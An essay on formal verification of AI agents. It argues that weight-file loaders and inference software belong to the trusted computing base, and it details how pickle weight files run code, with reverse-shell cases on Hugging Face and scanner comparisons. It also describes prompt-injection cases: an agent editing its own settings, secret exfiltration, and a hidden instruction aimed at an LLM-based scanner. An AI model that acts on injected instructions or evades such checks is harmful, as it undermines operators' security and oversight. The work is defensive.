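# Model loading and inference software in the trusted computing base of agent verification

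## What a proof assumes when it treats a model call as an arbitrary value

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property on every run. A verifier turns the program and its specification into a logical formula, which a theorem prover then tries to prove. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels and compilers this way. Some now apply the method to AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action and carry it out, for example by editing a file or calling a web service.

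Such a proof cannot cover the model itself, because the model consists of learned numbers for which nobody has a specification, and nobody can list its possible outputs. The usual approach is to prove properties of the ordinary software between the model and the outside world while allowing the model to return any output. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for a small agent framework. A property that holds for every possible output does not depend on how well the developers trained the model, or on whether a hostile web page has inserted instructions into its input.

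The argument assumes that a model call can affect the verified program only through the value it returns. This return-value assumption is easy to overlook because no line of the program expresses it. In practice, a model call relies on software that opens files of many gigabytes, often from strangers, rebuilds objects in memory from them, runs scripts that came with them and passes messages between processes. If any of this lets an attacker run code in the verified program's address space, the assumption is false, and the proved property may fail in the deployed system even if the proof contains no mistake.

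### A small agent and its proof

For example, suppose an agent asks a model for a file path and some text, then writes the text to that path. A guard permits the write only if the path lies under an allowed directory, which the program stores in a variable d. The operator has chosen /srv/agent/out. This fixed choice is called d₀ to distinguish it from the value of d at a given moment.

```
d := d₀
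load the model
repeat forever:
    havoc r                       (the model call; r is a path and a text)
    if under(r.path, d):
        assert under(r.path, d₀)
        write r.text to r.path
```

The verifier has to prove that whenever execution reaches the assert line, the path is under the operator's directory. To keep the example small, we assume that "under" compares full, normalized paths and that no symbolic link leads out of the directory.

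The word "havoc" comes from the intermediate languages into which verifiers translate programs. Leino (2016), in *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, defines it for one of these, Boogie, as a statement that sets the listed variables to arbitrary, "demonically chosen" values. One may picture an opponent who picks whichever value does the program most harm. Its exact meaning comes from a weakest-precondition rule. For a statement S and a condition Q, wp(S, Q) is the condition on the state before S which guarantees that S fails no assertion and that, if S finishes, Q is true afterwards. For havoc the rule is

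wp(havoc r, Q) = for every value v, Q[v/r]

where Q[v/r] is Q with v put in place of r. So Q is certain to hold after the model call exactly when it holds beforehand for every value the model could return.

The proof also needs the rules for "assert" and "if". An assertion adds its condition to whatever must hold afterwards, and a conditional requires its body to be safe only in the states where the test succeeds. Working backwards from the end of the loop body, where nothing remains to prove:

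1. Just before the assertion, the program needs under(r.path, d₀).
2. Just before the guard, it needs: if under(r.path, d), then under(r.path, d₀).
3. Just before the model call, it needs: for every v, if under(v.path, d), then under(v.path, d₀).

When d equals d₀, the two halves of line 3 are the same condition, so the line is true for every v. The program's first statement sets d to d₀ and no statement in the loop assigns to d, so d equals d₀ throughout the loop and the proof is complete. Without the guard, line 3 would read "for every v, under(v.path, d₀)", which is false when v.path is /etc/passwd.

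The most important fact in the proof is that the equality d = d₀, true after the first statement, still holds on every turn of the loop. The verifier can rely on this because the loop body never assigns to d. In the encoding that Leino gives, the verifier reads the program text to find the variables that the loop body assigns to, sets them all to arbitrary values that satisfy the declared loop invariant, and checks a single turn from there. For this loop, those variables include r and, if the proof models them, the contents of files. Since d is not among them, the verifier carries its old value into every turn, and the engineer need not declare an invariant about it.

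### The frame condition

A frame condition justifies that step. Banerjee, Naumann and Nikouei (2018) define it as the part of a method's contract that states which parts of the state a call may change, with the rest left as it was. Havoc has a frame condition built in. In *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs*, Barnett and Leino define havoc x as leading from a state s to any state t that agrees with s on every variable except possibly x. For the proof to apply to the agent, every real model call must therefore take a state s to s[r := v], which is identical to s except that r holds some value v.

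This half of the rule makes a strong assumption, that the call changes nothing on the machine except r. The other half assumes nothing about r. The proof fails if the call can also change d. In that case "havoc r" becomes "havoc r, d", and line 3 of the proof becomes: for every v and every directory e, if under(v.path, e), then under(v.path, d₀). This formula is false when e is "/", the root of the file system. No other proof would work, because a program whose model call can change d is unsafe.

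Such assumptions go unnoticed partly because specifications conventionally list only what a method may change and treat everything else as unchanged. The documentation of OpenJML, a verification tool for Java, explains that listing every variable a method leaves alone is impractical, in part because some of them are not visible to the method. In Dafny, the programming language that Leino's notes describe, a method without a "modifies" clause may not change anything that existed before the call. This is safe for an ordinary method because the verifier checks the method's body against that restriction. A model call has no body in the verified language. It runs Python, C++ and graphics-processor code that the verifier does not check, so omitting the clause amounts to an unproved claim that none of this code changes anything that existed before the call.

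The state also includes more than the program's variables. It includes the file system, since an attacker whose code can write files directly doesn't need to deceive the guard, and the guard's own instructions, which are stored in memory like any other data. Arbitrary code execution, an attacker's ability to run instructions of their choice on the machine, puts all of this state at risk.

### A valid proof and a false property

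Suppose the weight file, which holds the model's learned numbers, uses a format that can also contain code, and the loader runs that code inside the agent's process. The table shows the steps of one such run.

| Moment | Value of d | Value of r | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | /srv/agent/out | none | The program assigns d₀ to d |
| Loading | / | none | Instructions in the weight file reassign d |
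| Model call | / | /srv/shared/report.txt, with a page of sales totals | The model returns a path and a text |
| Guard | / | unchanged | The test succeeds, because every path lies under / |
| Write | / | unchanged | The text lands outside /srv/agent/out |

A person reading the log would find an ordinary report in a shared folder, and a filter that searched the model's answers for suspicious content would let this one through. The theorem is still true of the program as written, but it covers only runs in which loading doesn't change d, and loading changed d in this run. The assertion doesn't help either, because verifiers use it to generate the proof and compilers normally drop it. If it were kept as a run-time check, the hostile instructions could alter its copy of d₀ as easily as they altered d.

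The damage happened before the loop began, during a step that a proof about model calls may not mention. Barnett and Leino let a program start in an arbitrary initial state and state whatever the proof needs to know about it as an assumption at the top. In a deployed agent, that assumption has to hold after loading. Loading the model first and assigning d afterwards would prevent the run in the table, but it would not stop a file whose instructions replace the function "under" with one that always returns yes, or one that leaves a background thread running to reassign d between the guard's test and the write.

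The return-value assumption must therefore cover both the loading step and the loop that follows. When the loop begins, the variables, the program's code and the set of running threads must match the proof's starting state. From then on, each call must change the state s only by setting r to v, giving s[r := v], and nothing left over from loading may run between calls.

Hangs and crashes do not violate the guard's property, because if the model never replies, the agent never writes. This is a safety property, a claim that some bad event never happens. Weakest preconditions of the kind used above cover only safety properties, not liveness properties, which claim that some good event eventually happens. Leino sets termination aside, and by Barnett and Leino's definition a correct program may run forever. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) calls a system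 fail-secure if the failure of an untrusted part may lead it to refuse access it should have granted, but never to grant access it should have refused. The guard is fail-secure against a silent model. A property such as "the agent stops within five seconds of a shutdown request", however, could fail if the model hangs. A supervisor program that restarts a crashed agent also reloads the model, so the assumption about the initial state must hold again.

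### The trusted computing base

Lampson and colleagues also define the trusted computing base as the small amount of software and hardware on which security depends, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. For a proof about an agent, it consists of every component whose failure could make the proved property false in the running system. In the example, these components include the verifier, the compiler, the language runtime, the operating system and the processor. They also include the specification, because a proof about the wrong directory is of little use.

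The US government's NIST glossary defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* differently, as the totality of protection mechanisms, including hardware, firmware and software, responsible for enforcing a security policy. A program that loads weight files doesn't protect or enforce anything, so an engineer looking for protection mechanisms would overlook it. The failure test includes it in the base because a faulty loader inside the agent's process can make the property false.

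A component is trusted if its failure can break the property, and trustworthy if it will not fail. The loader in the example is trusted but not trustworthy. Importing a library into the agent's process is enough to make the library trusted, even if nobody decided to trust it.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that in many agent systems the language model has become a central part of the trusted computing base, and a poor one. If a check correctly refuses forbidden requests 99 percent of the time, an attacker can exploit the other one percent. This objection doesn't apply to a guard like the one in the example, which compares two paths without consulting the model. But the model's file is still part of the trusted computing base because the loader has to read it, and the proof covers only the model's answers, not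 the bytes in that file.

These failures violate two of the principles set out by Christodorescu and colleagues. Tamper resistance requires that nothing outside the trusted computing base can alter its code or policy, so instructions that set d to "/" violate it. Complete mediation requires every request to pass through the check, and a loader that writes files directly bypasses that check. Policy tampering is already familiar in deployed agents. In one of their case studies, instructions hidden in untrusted content led Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, to use its ordinary ability to write files to edit its own settings. It could either add malicious commands to the list it would run automatically or add an attacker-controlled server. A proof that included the settings file in the state would have exposed the problem, because the model's answer alone could cause the change. The same proof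 would not cover a weight file that reassigns d, because that change occurs in code outside the verified program.

There are four things one can do with a component on which the property might depend:

- Verify it, by proving that its code meets a specification. This is what the example does with the guard.
- Trust it, by accepting without proof that it behaves, and writing that down. Most projects do this with the processor and the operating system.
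- Confine it, by running it so that even hostile code inside it can reach only a stated set of resources. Whatever does the confining then has to be verified or trusted in its turn.
- Abstract it as a value, by replacing it in the proof with havoc.

Abstracting a model call as "havoc r", which assigns r an arbitrary value, takes the least effort. The abstraction is accurate only if the component making the call affects nothing except r. That assumption can rest only on a proof about the component's code, a decision to trust the code without proof, or confinement. The software that runs language models is so large and changes so quickly that a full proof is a distant prospect, so the practical choice is mostly between trust and confinement. Many deployments chose trust by default when someone installed a package.

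### The stages of a model call

In the example, "the model" covers at least seven operations. The frame condition depends on which code runs in each operation and who controls the bytes that code reads.

First, a program downloads the model files from a public hub or copies them from a disk. The model's publisher controls their contents, as does anyone who has gained access to the publisher's account or can alter the copy on the hosting site or in a local cache. Lampson and colleagues observe that one can fetch a digitally signed message from an untrusted place and still be confident who signed it, which removes the storage and the network from the trusted computing base but not the signer. Similarly, a checksum can verify which bytes arrived but not what they do.

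Next, the loader deserializes the weights, meaning it rebuilds objects in memory from the file. The publisher chooses every byte the loader reads, including the weight values, the names and shapes of the arrays, and the lengths in the header. A file in pickle, Python's general object format, is in effect a small program that the loader runs. A simpler format still needs a parser, which may have bugs.

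Running a model requires code that describes how to combine its weights. Often this code is part of an installed library, and the library's maintainers control it. A model with an unusual design may come with its own Python files, so the publisher of the weights also writes part of the program, and importing the files runs that code.

The loading software then sets up the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers a model reads and back again, and the chat template, a small script that arranges the messages of a conversation into a single text. Both usually come in the same download as the weights, so the publisher controls them. Unlike the weights, the template runs again with each new conversation, on messages that may contain text from users, documents and web pages.

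The arithmetic runs in numerical kernels, which are compiled routines for multiplying large arrays, mostly on graphics processors. Chip makers and library authors write the kernels, the publisher supplies the weights, and anyone who writes part of the prompt influences the other inputs. As long as a kernel only computes, bad inputs produce only bad numbers, and havoc covers those because it lets the model call return any value. But a kernel that uses a wrong length or index without checking it may read or write memory outside its array, which havoc does not cover.

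In larger installations, an inference server holds the weights and answers requests. It typically consists of several processes, perhaps on several machines, which send one another messages about what to compute next. The designers expect these messages to come from the server's own processes, but others could send them if they can reach the channel, and on a badly configured network anyone may be able to. Requests from outside also contain bytes that the client chose.

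Finally, a parser turns the model's output into r. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence this output, so it is safest to treat all of it as the attacker's. Havoc assigns an arbitrary value to r, which is the parser's output, but the attacker's text is the parser's input. The proof therefore covers a parser that returns a wrong path, but not one that executes part of the text before returning a correct path.

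Roughly the first four operations happen once, at startup, and fall under the assumption about the initial state. The others, together with the template, recur at every call and fall under the assumption about each step. Attacks on loading would come mainly from whoever publishes or distributes the files, while attacks on running could come from anyone who can get text in front of the model, which includes many people if the agent reads the web.

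### Reading a security advisory

Published flaws in this software usually carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, an identifier made of a year and a serial number. Authorized organizations, including software vendors, assign these numbers to flaws in a public catalogue. For example, Christodorescu and colleagues describe CVE-2025-55284, a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that allowed hidden instructions to make the agent read secrets and send them out inside requests for internet addresses. The number only names the flaw, so that advisories, software updates and inventories of installed packages can all refer to the same one.

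Many advisories include a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical". The base score combines the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability with how an attacker reaches the flaw (over a network, or only through something on the machine itself), how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user must act. Version 4.0 computes the score differently, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

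A score measures a flaw's general severity, but a proof depends only on whether the flaw lets an attacker change anything other than r. Flaws with nearly equal scores can differ on this. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets any stranger on the network crash a server, and do nothing else, typically scores 7.5, while one that runs an attacker's code when a user opens a malicious file typically scores 7.8. The guard's property still holds after the crash, but it no longer holds if the malicious file is opened in the agent's process. The leak in Claude Code doesn't violate the property, which restricts where the agent writes and doesn't cover secrets.

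### A model in the agent's process and a model over a network

Where the seven operations run matters as much as how well they are written. When the agent loads the model into its own process, all seven share memory with d. Python doesn't isolate code within a process, so any code running there can find the module that contains d and reassign d, and compiled code can overwrite the memory directly. The return-value assumption then holds only if every loader, template engine, kernel and parser is free of exploitable flaws, including undiscovered ones. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a security assessment holds only for the versions it examined, and that a change to the trusted computing base requires a new assessment. When the model runs in the agent's process, upgrading the tokenizer library therefore requires a new assessment.

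If the model runs on a separate server that the agent reaches over a network, an attacker who gains full control of that server through a weight file can send any answer, a different answer each time, or none. Havoc already covers every possible answer, and a missing answer cannot violate a safety property. The separation between the machines enforces the frame condition, which the proof had only asserted, because the attacker's code runs in memory that does not contain d.

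Some code still runs on the agent's side, including the network client, the decoder that reads the server's reply and usually the parser that produces r. Many agents also load a tokenizer locally, along with files from the model's publisher, to count tokens before they send a request. These components are much smaller than an inference server, but they belong in the trusted computing base.

Running the model behind a network address does not guarantee that it is isolated from the agent. A server on the same machine, under the same user account as the agent, has its own memory but can access the agent's files. Hostile code in the server could write outside /srv/agent/out without going through the guard, or edit the configuration from which the agent reads d at its next start. On some systems it could also attach to the agent's process as a debugger does. A server on another machine poses similar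 risks if it holds a password for the agent's host or mounts its disk. Moving the model out of the agent's process helps only to the extent that the new arrangement, such as a restricted account, a container or a separate computer, prevents the server from changing the state that the proof treats as unchanged.

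## How loading a pickle weight file runs code

Loading a pickle means running it as a program, so a weight file in Python's pickle format can reassign the agent's directory variable d without exploiting any flaw in the loader. Pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, the main library for building models, according to *Pickle Scanning*, a guide by Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for models. PyTorch file names usually end in .pt, .pth or .bin, and the files are typically ZIP archives with a pickle inside.

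Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used a restricted loader by default, which permits only listed functions and classes, but programs can switch it off. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-processing library, flair, that switches it off because its own models would not load otherwise. With the restriction off, Python's ordinary pickle loader runs whatever the file contains.

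### The pickle machine

In comments in the source code, Python's developers define a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The program is a sequence of one-byte instructions called opcodes, some of which are followed by a number, some text or a name. The pickle machine is the part of the loader that carries out these instructions.

The pickle machine keeps data in a stack and a memo. Opcodes add Python objects to the top of the stack or remove them from it. The memo stores objects by number so that later opcodes can fetch them again. This lets two layers of a model that shared one array before saving still share it after loading. The machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP, then returns the object on top of the stack.

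Most opcodes only build data. *Never a dill moment*, by Trail of Bits, a security company that wrote a pickle analysis tool, traces the stream for the list [1, '2', {3: 4}]. The machine pushes an empty list, the number 1, the text '2', an empty dictionary and the numbers 3 and 4. SETITEM then stores 4 in the dictionary under the key 3, APPENDS moves the three finished items into the list, and STOP returns it. Loading this file satisfies the frame condition because only the stack and the memo have changed, and the loader discards both.

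The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, so one might expect the format to be harmless. But some opcodes act on the Python program in which the machine is running. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, a study of pickle files on Hugging Face, sort them into three kinds:

| Kind | Opcodes | Possible effect outside the stack and memo |
|---|---|---|
| Import | GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL, EXT1, EXT2, EXT4 | Loads a module, which runs the code at the module's top level |
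| Call | REDUCE, NEWOBJ, NEWOBJ_EX, INST, OBJ, BUILD | Runs a function, a class's constructor or an object's method for restoring itself |
| Alter | BUILD, SETITEM, SETITEMS, APPEND, APPENDS, ADDITEMS | Writes into an existing object, which may belong to the running program |

A pickle file can import and call functions, including exec, which runs any text as Python code. The text can contain loops and conditions, so the pickle machine's limits do not restrict what a file can do.

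A file can also do damage without calling a function. Suppose the agent keeps d in a dictionary of settings at the top level of one of its modules. GLOBAL can fetch any named object from a module, including that dictionary, and SETITEM can then store "/" in it. Whoever writes the file would have to know the module and dictionary names, but anyone can look these up if the agent is open source. Qin and colleagues built a test file that similarly altered one of Python's internal tables, so that a later opcode fetched a different function from the one it appeared to name.

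### A stream that calls print

The following stream calls print, Python's function for displaying text. The table shows the stack after each opcode, with the top of the stack on the right.

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL builtins print | Imports the module "builtins" and pushes its function print | print |
| UNICODE hello | Pushes a text | print, "hello" |
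| TUPLE1 | Wraps the top item as a list of arguments with one entry | print, ("hello",) |
| REDUCE | Takes off the arguments and the function, calls print("hello") and pushes the result | None |
| STOP | Takes off the top item and returns it | empty |

The word "hello" appears on the screen during REDUCE. The loader returns None because Python functions with nothing to return produce None. The documentation for Python's *pickle* module includes a similar stream that runs an operating system command. The command prints "hello world", and the loader returns 0, the operating system's code for success.

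A program that expected weights would detect the problem if it received None. An attacker can avoid this by putting the first four opcodes in front of a genuine weight file. REDUCE then leaves None at the bottom of the stack, and the genuine opcodes build the weights on top of it. STOP returns the top item, the weights, and the loader discards the None. Hugging Face's guide demonstrates this with a saved sentence in place of weights. Loading the altered file displays an inserted message and then returns the same sentence as the clean file.

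Let m be the variable in the proof that receives the model. The frame condition requires loading to take a state s to s[m := v], where v is the loaded model. Here m has the right value, but loading also printed to the screen. Replacing print with exec lets the file change anything the process can write, including d and the guard's code. No test of m can detect this, because m is correct. An accurate proof must therefore model loading a pickle from an untrusted publisher as a havoc of every variable, file and instruction the process can write, and the guard's property is no longer provable after that command.

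### Why the format includes function calls

Many Python objects cannot be saved by copying their contents. An array may consist of a pointer to memory that another program will not have, and an open file is a connection that closes when the program ends. A class can define a method called `__reduce__` that returns instructions for rebuilding such an object. The instructions must include a function and the arguments to call it with. They can also include saved attributes, list entries, dictionary entries and a function for restoring the attributes.

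When a program saves the object, Python calls `__reduce__` and writes the function's name and the arguments into the stream, followed by a REDUCE opcode. When another program loads the stream, the pickle machine finds the function by name and calls it. In an example from Kellas and colleagues, the author of an array class wrote its `__reduce__` method to name a function that reads weights from a file, so that the function would run during loading.

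A pickle file can run arbitrary code even though it stores functions and classes only by name, without their code. It can call only what is already installed on the machine that loads it, but that includes `exec`, which comes with every copy of Python and runs code supplied as text. An attacker's own class does not have to exist on the victim's machine. Its `__reduce__` method runs on the attacker's computer when the file is saved, and the file contains only the name of the function that the method returned and the arguments to call it with.

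Loading a benign file can also have effects outside the program. Python's documentation gives the example of a class that reads a text file line by line. When a program loads a saved object of this class, the object's restoring method reopens the text file and reads forward to the line where it left off. Ordinary weight files also use the GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes to rebuild arrays and layers, so their presence does not indicate an attack.

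Python's documentation states that the pickle module "is not secure" and tells programmers to load only data they trust. Early versions checked whether a class had been marked as safe to load. According to comments in Chromium's copy of the code, Python 2.3 removed these checks along with "any pretense" that loading a stranger's pickle might be safe, because nobody had done the analysis needed to guarantee it and no use of the format seemed to justify the work. When Trail of Bits contacted PyTorch's maintainers about the sharing of pickled models, the maintainers replied that users were responsible for checking where a model came from.

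Advisories therefore tend to name the program that loads an untrusted pickle, not pickle itself. For example, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a flaw in a popular library of image models, which the maintainers fixed in version 1.0.26. Opening a malicious checkpoint (a saved set of weights) let an attacker run code "in the context of the current process". If an agent loads the checkpoint itself, d is stored in that process. An engineer who looks only for open CVEs could miss a program that deliberately calls the ordinary pickle loader, because its developers may not consider the call a flaw.

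### Code that runs before the model exists

Qin and colleagues divide model loading into three stages. The library finds the pickle inside the archive, the pickle machine runs it, and the resulting objects make up the model. An attacker's code runs in the second stage, before the model exists, so checks of the finished model's structure or its answers to test questions happen too late to stop it.

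The pickle machine executes opcodes as it reads them, without first checking that the whole stream is valid, so code in a pickle can run even if loading fails. Researchers at ReversingLabs, a security company, demonstrated this with a valid pickle that creates a small text file when loaded. They inserted a stray opcode just before STOP and loaded the pickle. Python reported an error and returned no object, but the text file had already been created.

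So a load can change the state and return nothing. Unlike a simple crash, such a failure can violate the guard's property, because the file may already have reassigned d. An agent that catches the error and loads a backup model continues running in whatever state the first file left. Restarting the process clears its memory but does not undo changes to files.

An attacker may also delay the harm. Kellas and colleagues consider files that replace one of the model object's methods with the attacker's function. Loading finishes normally, and the attacker's code runs when the agent first uses that method, perhaps in the middle of the verified loop. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (Trail of Bits, 2024) describes another kind of delay. The code in the pickle alters the model in memory during loading, so comparing the stored weights with those of a clean copy doesn't reveal the change.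 The code can also check the date or time zone first and act only on chosen machines. If it changes only the model's weights, the return-value assumption still holds, because havoc allows any answer. But the same code could just as easily change d, and a test run on a developer's machine might not trigger it.

### Malicious files on public hubs

Several of the malicious files that researchers have found on Hugging Face open a reverse shell. The victim's computer connects to the attacker's and runs the commands it receives with all the rights of the user who loaded the model.

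The best-known early cases come from 2024, when JFrog, a company that sells tools for managing software packages, was scanning new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports about 100 models with harmful payloads, after removing false positives. One, from a new user called baller423, opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network. On systems other than Windows, it opened the shell in a background thread so that loading could continue.

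JFrog suspected that researchers had made this file. Soon after its removal, an account called star23 uploaded near-copies with different addresses, at least one with a warning not to download it. JFrog's staff then connected to the attacker's server from a decoy computer stocked with false passwords. The connection lasted a day, and nobody sent a command. JFrog found that most of the payloads on the hub came from researchers or bug hunters, and that some only opened the calculator. But it objected to tests that connect strangers' computers to a real outside address. Users had also reported another of star23's models as dangerous.

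For *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Hou and colleagues ran a detection tool for three months on a copy of the hub kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Among 705,991 model repositories they found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800, published between March 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 76 used pickle or a close relative of it, and the other 15 used a feature of Keras, another model library, that can also contain code. Some of the 91 were harmless demonstrations by researchers, but the tool may have missed other malicious models because it could recognize only patterns that its developers had anticipated.

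ReversingLabs made its test file with the stray opcode after finding two models whose pickle streams were broken in the same way. Each stream started with a reverse shell and became invalid soon afterwards, a technique the company named "nullifAI". The hub's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, dates the discovery to February, when the case became public.

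These two files were probably tests as well. Their author had compressed them in the 7z format instead of the ZIP format PyTorch expects, so PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a proof of concept. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* adds that one file's name, "ballr7", resembles the names in JFrog's earlier cases. However, the shells connected to a real address.

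By contrast, *From .pth to p0wned*, a report that the security company Rapid7 last updated in July 2026, describes files that delivered working malware. A single account had uploaded several .pth files, two of which were 495 bytes, far too small for a useful model. Loading either one ran a command that downloaded a script and executed it without saving it to disk. The script fetched and started a program made with VShell, a tool for controlling other people's computers that can run commands, transfer files and operate entirely in memory. The attacker hid the controlling server behind Cloudflare's tunnelling service. Rapid7's researchers found the files while searching for malicious pickles, and Hugging Face already displayed a warning about them. The report does not identify any victims.

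*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), an advisory on a personal website, describes a case from March 2026 in which a repository was presented as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 language model but contained no weights. It held a 10-kilobyte pickle with a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. Hugging Face counted 108 downloads in the three days before the discovery, and none of its scanners had raised a warning. The download count doesn't show how many people loaded the file, if any did. The advisory treats the case as an attack, but it may have been an experiment, since the organization's name on the hub was LQCTestingSpace and the uploader had revised the repository a dozen times in two days.

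The proof doesn't depend on the author's intent. A reverse shell violates the frame condition whether a researcher or a criminal wrote it, because it gives the same access to whoever controls the address it connects to.

The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Protect AI, a security company working with Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. That is roughly one model in 80, about a hundred times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found. But an issue is something a scanner flagged, and it may well be harmless. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand 21 pickle files that the hub had marked "unsafe" and found that all were benign.

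### How common pickle files are

Three studies have measured how many models on Hugging Face use pickle, each with a different population.

| Study | Population | How the researchers identified pickle | Share with pickle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Models on the hub in July 2024, whatever their popularity; a repository with several formats counts more than once | File extension | Over 55% |
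| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 | File extension | 44.9% |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads | The hub's scan results, with individual checks of files that had none | 9.3% (929 repositories) |

The drop from 44.9 to 9.3 percent does not by itself show that pickle use is declining. Kellas and colleagues counted every popular repository, including old ones whose owners had added a copy in a safer format, such as safetensors, and left the pickle in place. Qin and colleagues counted only repositories from a single recent year. Both figures could be correct even if no existing repository had changed. New publishers may well be turning away from pickle, but showing this would require a figure for repositories created in an earlier year,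 counted the same way.

The difference in method probably explains little of the gap. Qin and colleagues began with 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle and concluded that 9,544 were pickles. Counting by extension alone would have inflated their total by about six percent.

Downloads are another ambiguous measure. Kellas and colleagues found that people downloaded repositories with pickle files more than 2.1 billion times a month. About 1.7 billion of these downloads were of repositories that also offered safetensors, and the count does not show which file a program then loaded. The remaining 400 million or so were of repositories with pickle alone. For a particular agent, the engineer has to find out which file the loader opens, because a repository that offers a safer format may still contain a pickle.

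Even well-known publishers do not always use a safer format. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM published some of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified, and the most popular of these had 7.2 million downloads a month.

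## Scanning, restricting or converting a pickle file

If a publisher offers a model only as a pickle, an engineer can scan the file before loading it, load it with a restricted loader, or convert it to a data-only format on another machine. The proof requires that loading any file changes only m, the variable that receives the model. Scanning cannot establish this, but a restricted loader can if its own code is sound. Converting the file replaces the pickle loader with a simpler one.

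### How scanners use lists of names

A pickle normally has to name each function or class that it imports, so a scanner can collect these names without running the file. The scanner can then flag either the names on a denylist of those known to be dangerous, such as exec, or every name that isn't on an allowlist of those known to be harmless. Qin and colleagues tested three existing tools. Protect AI's ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, Trail of Bits' Fickling uses an allowlist, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on its uploads, combines the two.

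A denylist misses whatever its maintainers did not think of. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan failed to flag nine of 84 malicious files. Five called functions that were not on the list, and three used functions such as NumPy's load to bring in a second payload that the scanner never examined. The ninth had an early STOP opcode, where the scanner stopped reading. Python's loader also stops there, so that file was dangerous only in combination with another file.

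An allowlist can flag benign files. Fickling's default list permits only a few built-in names, such as set and bool, but ordinary weight files use functions from PyTorch and other libraries. As a result, Fickling flagged nearly every benign file that Qin and colleagues tested it on.

Some names, such as Python's getattr, belong on neither list because they have both harmless and dangerous uses. The getattr function fetches a named part of an object. Ultralytics' YOLO image-recognition models use it to fetch a method of their detection layer, but an attacker could use it to reach a dangerous function. Most of the 21 benign files that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" were YOLO models of this kind.

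### DITTO's emulation of the pickle machine

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, examines what a file does with each function as well as which functions it names. It works in four steps:

1. PyTorch, or whichever library normally loads the file, opens it and finds the pickle stream. DITTO intercepts the stream just before the pickle machine would run it.
2. An emulator carries out the routine opcodes. For a suspicious import, call or alteration, it creates a placeholder that records the operation and its inputs. If a later opcode uses the placeholder, the emulator records that too.
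3. Starting from the suspicious operations, DITTO follows these records backwards and discards every step that did not contribute to them. This reduces the average trace from 2,995 steps to 404.
4. A language model reads the remaining steps and labels the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

The emulator recorded 258 steps for one malicious file, and DITTO kept two: the import of Python's eval function and a call that passed it a string of code.

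The first step matters because a scanner that searches on its own for the stream may look in the wrong place. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all failed to analyze seven test files that packaged the stream in unusual ways, although the ordinary libraries loaded them.

Qin and colleagues compared the four scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The error rates in the table cover only the files that each tool could analyze.

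| Scanner | Files analyzed, out of 1,051 | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 score | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious files caught, and a perfect score is 1. ModelScan's score is too high because it leaves out the malicious files that the scanner could not analyze. ModelScan missed seven malicious files, and its miss rate of 8.4 percent implies that it analyzed only 83 of the 92. If the other nine also count as misses, its miss rate is about 17 percent.

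DITTO's verdicts come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight language model, and depend heavily on the choice of model. When Qin and colleagues substituted GPT-4.1-nano, a small and older OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. The 24 missed files were demonstrations that, for example, ran a command to print a message. A model could understandably call such a file harmless, but it violates the frame condition because running a command changes something other than m. The proof depends on the frame condition, while DITTO's language model judges whether a file is malicious.

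The language model also makes mistakes that have nothing to do with the file. DITTO raised 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of those alarms the model's explanation described normal loading while its verdict was "likely malicious". Attackers may also be able to make the model miss a malicious file, since it reads text that they wrote. Qin and colleagues hid an instruction to ignore warnings, together with a harmful command, in a trace of more than 800 steps. DITTO caught the attack, but they accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed. Christodorescu and colleagues' objection to language models in the trusted computing base applies here too, because an attacker needs only one file that the model misjudges.

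### What the error rates imply

Suppose DITTO misses a fraction p of all malicious files. The chance that it catches 92 out of 92 is then (1 − p)⁹². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/92) ≈ 0.032.

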